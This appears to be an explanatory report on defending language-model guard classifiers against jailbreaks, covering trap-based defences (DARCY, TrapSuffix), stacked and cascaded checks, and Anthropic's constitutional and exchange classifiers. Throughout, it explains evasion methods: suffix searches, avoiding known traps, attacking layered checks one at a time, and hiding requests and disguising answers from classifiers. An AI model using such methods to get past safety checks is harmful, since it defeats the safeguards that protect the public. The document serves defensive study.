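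DARCY deliberately gives the classifier a weakness and then watches for anyone who uses it:

1. The developer chooses several trap words for each verdict that an attacker might want. To protect the verdict "positive", for example, a program picks words that push negative reviews strongly towards "positive".
2. The developer adds these words to some negative reviews, labels them "positive", and trains the classifier on them along with the normal data.
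3. The developer trains a small detector to recognise texts with traps from the activations in the classifier's last layer.

An attacker who searches for a trigger should now find a trap, because the traps are effective at changing the verdict. The detector can also catch words that resemble a trap, which an exact string match would miss.

The training in step 2 is the reverse of adversarial training because it deliberately uses wrong labels. The developer would train a guard to pass harmful texts that contain a trap. If the detector failed, anybody who knew a trap could use it as a universal string to get harmful texts past the guard.

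Le and colleagues tested DARCY against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. When the attacker used the standard search and knew nothing about the traps, DARCY's AUROC was about 0.99 in most cases and its average false-positive rate was below 1%. A better attacker changed the search to skip the most promising words. The table gives the share of this attacker's texts that each detector caught when protecting BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters. The last detector uses no traps; its developer ran the attack several times and trained it on the triggers the attack found.

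| Task | One trap per verdict | Five traps | Trained on found triggers | Harmless texts flagged, five traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50.7% | 85.3% | 95.2% | 4.0% |
| Film reviews, second collection | 1.6% | 89.4% | 82.5% | 1.6% |
| Opinion or fact | 41.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 6.2% |
| News topics | 40.7% | 94.0% | 84.0% | 0.1% |

One trap was not enough. Five worked much better, but they outperformed the simpler detector on only three of the four tasks. The news-topic task was the only one with a false-positive rate low enough for a chat service that can refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

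Another attacker knew that there were traps but didn't have the detector. They ran ten searches, treated the results as likely traps, and trained a copy of the detector to practise against. With one trap per verdict, the share of attacks caught fell almost to zero. With more than five traps it was about 90% in most cases, and with ten or more it exceeded 98%. Running more searches didn't help the attacker much, because the searches kept finding the same few traps. An attacker who combined the copied detector with the modified search was harder to catch, but 15 traps stopped that attack, and 30 stopped a more extreme version.

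DARCY did not hold against an attacker who had the real detector. The attacker could search for triggers that changed the verdict without setting off the detector, and detection fell sharply regardless of the number of traps. The defence can therefore work against an attacker who has the classifier's weights and knows that it contains traps, but only if the detector stays secret. That is possible when a company runs the guard on its own servers, but not when a developer publishes the complete guard for download.

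The experiments are also old and small by current standards. Le and colleagues tested one attack on classifiers that sort reviews and news, not on guard models. DARCY relies on the attacker searching for a single phrase that works on every text, so an attack that adapts to each text might not find the traps.

### Traps in the base model

In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) put traps in the base model instead of a classifier. They wanted every search for a suffix either to fail or to end with a string that the developer can recognise. They chose 100 trap tokens that are rare in ordinary text and trained a small set of extra weights to shape what a search encounters.

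Suffix searches usually try to lower a loss *L*, which is small when the model is likely to begin the harmful answer that the attacker wants. For a random suffix *S*, Du and colleagues made a copy *S′* that contains a trap token. One part of the training penalises

max(0, L(S′) − L(S) + 0.42).

This penalty disappears once L(S′), the loss of the suffix with the trap, is at least 0.42 lower than L(S), the loss of the suffix without it, so a search should prefer the trap. Another part of the training raises L(S′) so that the trap doesn't produce the harmful answer. If L(S′) rises to 2.0, L(S) has to rise to at least 2.42 to avoid the penalty.

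The training has two more parts aimed at the attacker's search. One adjusts the model's gradients to point towards trap tokens. The other teaches the model to respond to a trap with a harmless answer that doesn't sound like a refusal, because some attack programs stop as soon as the output contains no refusal words. As a result, between 96% and 100% of the successes reported by one such program were false.

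To trace an attack, the developer checks whether the prompt contains any trap tokens. This is a string filter, but the developer chose the strings before the attack and then trained the model to steer attackers towards them. With an ordinary filter, the developer has to guess what the next attack string will look like.

Du and colleagues ran five attacks on three base models, with 100 harmful requests for each combination. The average attack success rate fell from 53% without a defence to about 1%. (Their abstract gives "below 0.01%", but the results table lists 0.01 as a fraction.) They counted a jailbreak as stopped if its suffix contained a trap. Of the 124 jailbreaks, 109 were traceable. If all 124 came from the same 1,500 attempts, the model gave a harmful answer about 8% of the time.

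The relevant figure is 1% if a service blocks every prompt that contains a trap token, because the user then never sees the 109 harmful answers. It is 8% if the service only records the traces for later investigation, because the user has already received those answers.

Blocking would also stop harmless prompts that contain a trap token. Du and colleagues don't report how often that happens, and their statistics on ordinary instructions give only rough limits. For Vicuna, at least 10% of the texts contained a trap token. For the other two models, the share of trap tokens rounded to zero in at least 90% of the texts. Unless the true rates for those two models are far below 10%, blocking would cause too many false alarms for a chat service.

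The tracing result also depends heavily on one attack, which produced 91 of the 124 jailbreaks, all of them traceable. Across the other four attacks, the developer could trace 18 of 33. The training also lowered accuracy on a broad test of knowledge, by 0.7 points for Llama 3 8B, 1.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 4.2 for Vicuna 13B.

Du and colleagues then gave the attacker a list of 20% to 100% of the trap tokens to avoid. None of the attacks on 25 harmful requests succeeded, however many traps the attacker knew. But the share of suffixes containing a trap fell from 64% when the attacker knew a fifth of the traps to zero when the attacker knew them all. Tracing attacks therefore depends on keeping the traps secret, but making the attacker's search fail may not.

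The evidence for that second half is limited to one attack on one model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Without the defence, this attack succeeded on 28 of 100 requests, so 0 of 25 is unlikely to be luck, though the true success rate could still be as high as 11%. The choice of attack is a larger concern, because this one had produced only 9 jailbreaks across the three defended models. The attack that produced 91 would have been a much harder test, and nobody knows whether those 91 jailbreaks would still have worked if the attacker had avoided the traps.

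An attacker could also search for suffixes on the original model, which has no traps, and use them on the defended one. Du and colleagues tried this with the attack that had produced the 91 jailbreaks, and none of the suffixes worked. The suffixes were found without searching on the defended model, so the test doesn't show what a new search on that model could find.

### Failure or useful work?

If an attacker needs a long and expensive search to break a defence, the defence could be considered a failure, because one working string is enough and search programs keep improving. But it could also be considered useful, because some attackers will run out of money or patience, or be noticed, before they find one.

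Much depends on whether the attacker has to pay once or every time. Suppose that a search costs $2 and succeeds 80% of the time, so each success costs $2.50 on average. A defence that makes the search ten times as long and lowers its success rate to 20% raises the cost to $100. An attacker who needs a new string for each request may give up at that price. But if the string is universal and 10,000 people copy it, it costs each of them one cent. (These figures are invented.)

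The difficulty of an attack also depends on where the search takes place. If a guard's weights are public, attackers can search on their own computers for as long as they like, and the developer sees only the final string. A guard on a company's servers is harder to search against. If a service allowed 1,000 requests a day, trying the 25,600 candidates from Lee and colleagues' test would take almost 26 days for a single harmful request and fill the service's logs with nearly identical prompts. But Kanwat's attacker needed at most 300 tries, which would fit within one day's limit.

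The experiments give some support to both readings. In Jain and colleagues' tests, strings that also had to look ordinary were less effective, so the filter weakened the attacks it failed to detect. But Howe and colleagues found that the compute an attacker needs grows more slowly than the compute a developer spends on training. LADE stopped 24 out of 50 attacks, but if a second search had an independent 52% chance of getting past it, an attacker who searched twice would succeed 77% of the time.

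If anyone can download the guard, a successful adaptive attack means the defence has come close to failing, at least if the string works on many texts. The extra effort an attack takes could be real protection for a guard behind a service that limits requests and bans suspicious accounts, provided that a single harmful answer wouldn't do serious damage. To judge how much, a developer needs to know how the attack's success grows with the size of the search. Du and colleagues measured this for TrapSuffix and found no successes after 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 steps. Lee and colleagues tested LADE only with 200-step searches, so it might have caught far fewer than 24 prompts if the search had continued.

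## Do several checks in a row make up for the weakness of each?

Several checks together usually stop far more attacks than any one of them, but fewer than you would expect from multiplying their miss rates, because an attack that gets past one check is often more likely to get past the next. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, whose layered classifiers blocked most of what paid testers tried over thousands of hours, though people have still found ways past several versions.

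### Where a check can stand

A developer can check the prompt, the finished response, the response as the model writes it, or the prompt and response together. Checking the response as the model writes it saves the user from waiting, but the check has to judge incomplete text. Checking the prompt and response together provides more context, but the attacker wrote some of that text.

An attack on an output guard, such as the one in *PRP*, has to enter through the prompt. An input check therefore runs first, and a string filter there might catch the adversarial prefix before it reaches the output guard. This fails if the attacker disguises the string or the request well enough, since the harmful text may then appear only in the response.

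Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of checks. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defences that checked the prompt, rewrote it or checked the response. No single defence was always best, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection and made the base model only slightly less useful. The attacks were selected for their success against models without these defences, so an attack designed for a particular combination might work much better.

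### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless texts, and their mistakes are independent. The combined error rates depend on how many checks must flag a text before the system blocks it.

| Rule for blocking | Attacks missed | Harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One check on its own | 10% | 1% |
| Any of the three flags the text | 0.1% | 2.97% |
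| At least two flag it | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three flag it | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts, and their errors are independent. Blocking a text when any check flags it lowers the miss rate from 10% to 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001) but raises the false alarm rate from 1% to about 3% (1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03). To block at most 0.1% of harmless texts, a developer would have to limit each check's false alarm rate to about 0.03%. That requires higher thresholds, which would make each check miss more attacks and undo part of the gain.

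The independence assumption matters even more. Suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three checks for a shared reason, such as a language that none of them handles well. If each check misses 10% of attacks overall, the system misses 5.01%, about 50 times the 0.1% we would get by multiplying the three miss rates. A fourth check with the same weakness could not bring the total below 5%.

Checks are likely to share weaknesses if developers train them on the same data or build them from the same model. An adversarially trained guard model and a string filter could complement each other because they detect different things. For example, Howe and colleagues' adversarially trained classifiers resisted strings that got past a perplexity filter.

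The multiplication also assumes that an attacker has to beat every check at once. If one try in a thousand beats each of two independent checks, only one in a million beats both. But an attacker who can work on each check separately needs only about 2,000 tries on average, so a refusal shouldn't reveal which check caused it. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that a staged attack succeeded 71% of the time against a layered system, compared with 0% for standard attacks.

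### How Anthropic trained its first classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues put one classifier on the prompt and another on the response. They began with a "constitution", a list in plain language of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes obtaining restricted chemicals, while the harmless list includes common medicines and school chemistry. They then produced the training data in four steps:

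1. A language model without refusal training wrote requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removed any accidental refusals.
3. The researchers varied the texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes in several ways at once.
4. A model that had read descriptions of known jailbreaks wrote further attacks.

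The data included altered texts, both harmless and harmful. The researchers looked for weaknesses between versions and updated the data when they found one. This is adversarial training only in a loose sense, because they didn't search for the worst string at every training step.

The output classifier has to predict, after each token, whether the whole response will be harmful. Its loss adds up the mistakes at every position:

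λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1, …, T

where:

- y is the correct label for the whole response, which has T tokens.
- p_t is the predicted probability of harm after t tokens.
- L_BCE is the same loss as in ordinary guard training, with p_t as the score.
- L_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets how much it counts.

At the start of training, p_t is just the classifier's score s_t at the current token. It gradually becomes the highest score so far:

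p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t)

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. If the first three scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, then p_3 is 0.2 when ω is 0, 0.45 when ω is 0.5, and 0.7 when ω is 1. The maximum matches how the classifier works in use, because the system can't take back a decision to stop an answer. Starting with the current score makes the training more stable.

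### What the first version achieved

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part and together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of the 113 reports described a strategy that got all ten answers with even half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

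One reported attack seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The checks therefore also depend on the surrounding software to stop an answer once it is flagged.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer added, using a random sample of the participants' prompts.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
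|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. These numbers don't show how much the two classifiers' mistakes overlap. Measuring that would require testing the output classifier alone. The starting rate is only 16%, probably because many participants changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful.

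The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Because of this high rate of false alarms, the red-teaming results don't show how well a usable version would have resisted attacks.

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers that raised fewer false alarms and tested them on 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The attack success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. More than half of the attempts used techniques left out of the training data, so recognising familiar attacks doesn't fully explain the result. But the researchers also used these attempts to choose the thresholds, which may have made the result look slightly better.

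The improved classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 more refusals, too few to rule out chance. The refusal rate rose more for chemistry questions. In 117 of the 10,000 attempts, the output classifier flagged the answer only after the user would have seen enough to be harmful.

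A public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* post (2025), 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody got all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas it could update them in a real service.

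### Why the successor reads both sides

Further testing revealed a weakness in having one classifier check only the prompt and another check only the response. Attackers could hide a harmful request from the input classifier by scattering it through harmless material, and then have the model disguise its answer. The output classifier couldn't interpret the disguised answer because it hadn't seen the prompt.

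The disguises often made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. But the loss varied, so attackers might find a disguise that reduces the model's capability much less.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt, then rereads it with the response as the model writes. This design took 50% more compute than the old one, so they developed two versions that took less. The table compares all four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards.

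| System | Compute, relative to first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the separate classifiers. But the numbers are small, and if the two designs were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. For the final system, the corresponding probability is about one in seven. These estimates treat every query as an independent attempt, although one participant's queries are often variations on the same idea. The base models and some of the questions also changed between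 tests.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the baseline for that figure is the 0.38-point increase from 2025. The drop is only about a third when measured against the newer version of the separate classifiers in the table. The clearer improvement is in efficiency, since the final system adds only about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

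### Escalating instead of refusing

The last two systems in the table save compute with a cascade. A small classifier checks every conversation and sends the suspicious ones to a larger classifier for a decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only adds some computation. In the final system, it escalated 5.5% of ordinary traffic, about 110 times the share that the system refused.

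Unlike a system that blocks on any flag, a cascade misses every attack that its first stage misses, because those attacks never reach the second stage. The developer therefore has to set the first stage's threshold low enough to catch nearly every attack, even if that means escalating a lot of harmless text.

The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, a simple formula for computing a score from the base model's activations. The model calculates these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an example model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

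Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is tricky because the label applies to the whole exchange. If a harmful answer begins with a harmless sentence, ordinary training would push the probe to flag that sentence too. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and then weight the loss at each position by

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_j / τ), summed over all positions j

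where z_t is the averaged score at position t, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. They set τ to 1. Averaged scores of −2, 0 and 3 would get weights of 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. In a harmful exchange, the probe therefore learns mostly from the part it already finds suspicious. In a harmless exchange, the same weights penalise a single confident false alarm heavily.

When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines both opinions into one score:

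z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.2. The developer sets one threshold for this combined score, so adding a second score doesn't automatically add false alarms.

In a test on about 7,000 stored red-teaming exchanges, combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. The probe's scores were also less correlated with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores were with each other. This supports the arithmetic above, since a different kind of check adds more than another of the same kind.

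A string filter could help in a similar way. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter flagged 8.9% of harmless instructions. That is far too many to refuse, but Cunningham and colleagues' first two-stage system escalated a similar share of its traffic, about 10%, to its second stage. A developer could escalate any text that either the filter or the first classifier flags. The filter could then catch some attacks that the classifier missed, and its false alarms would use extra computation instead of causing refusals.

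Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging but doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later reported an optimised attack that evaded Anthropic's deployed classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the base model.

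OpenAI also uses layers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system in which a small classifier detects dangerous topics and a larger one then examines those conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that layered safeguards are increasingly common, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

### When a string gets through

If an attack gets past every check, a log of past conversations lets the developer find out how it worked, look for other uses of the same string, suspend the accounts involved and retrain the guard. Peng and colleagues showed that one example can be enough for retraining if the developer generates variants of it.

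Noticing the attack is the hard part, because no check flagged it. The attacker's earlier failed attempts may be in the log, and outside researchers also report jailbreaks, sometimes for a reward.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes regular updates to a guard that the company Sangfor deployed at the end of March 2026. Between April and June, its developers monitored the traffic that the guard had let through. They found six kinds of threat it had missed, three new disguises and three kinds of harm it hadn't covered, and trained a new version of the guard for each.

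Researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity classifiers of Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. The US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could do the same work.

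The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 99% figure applies only to a technique that Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

Updates can also reduce false alarms. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology requests diverted to another model. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives, partly because the new rules allow the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Neither announcement gives a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifiers became more accurate or just more permissive.

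Fable 5 also shows how a developer can make false alarms less harmful to users. When a biology classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it, so the user usually gets some help instead of a refusal. This lets the developer set a stricter threshold, but only if the less capable model can't provide the dangerous information.

Retraining can't take back answers that attackers have already received. If a string works for 13 days and attackers use it 200 times a day (invented figures), they get 2,600 answers before the update. A faster update would reduce that number, but it wouldn't prevent the first answer.

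How much the first answers matter depends on what the attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of a project in which all 50 steps must succeed. With full help from an unguarded model, the attacker completes each step 95% of the time and the whole project about 8% of the time. With the partial help that the best red-teamer got, those chances fall to 77% and about 0.0002%. The exact numbers mean little, because the model assumes that the steps are independent and that failed steps can't be retried. But it illustrates why cutting off access early could prevent a complicated project and wouldn't help if a single answer were enough.

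An update also protects only the service that installs it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, points out that an attacker stopped by one model can look for another that will help. Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to take a long time to fix because they exploit a basic capability of the model.

Keeping logs can also conflict with customers' privacy. Some business customers don't want the developer to store their conversations, and Anthropic plans to let them keep the data in cloud storage they control. With a downloadable guard, the developer has no central log, and everyone who runs the old version remains exposed until they install the new one.
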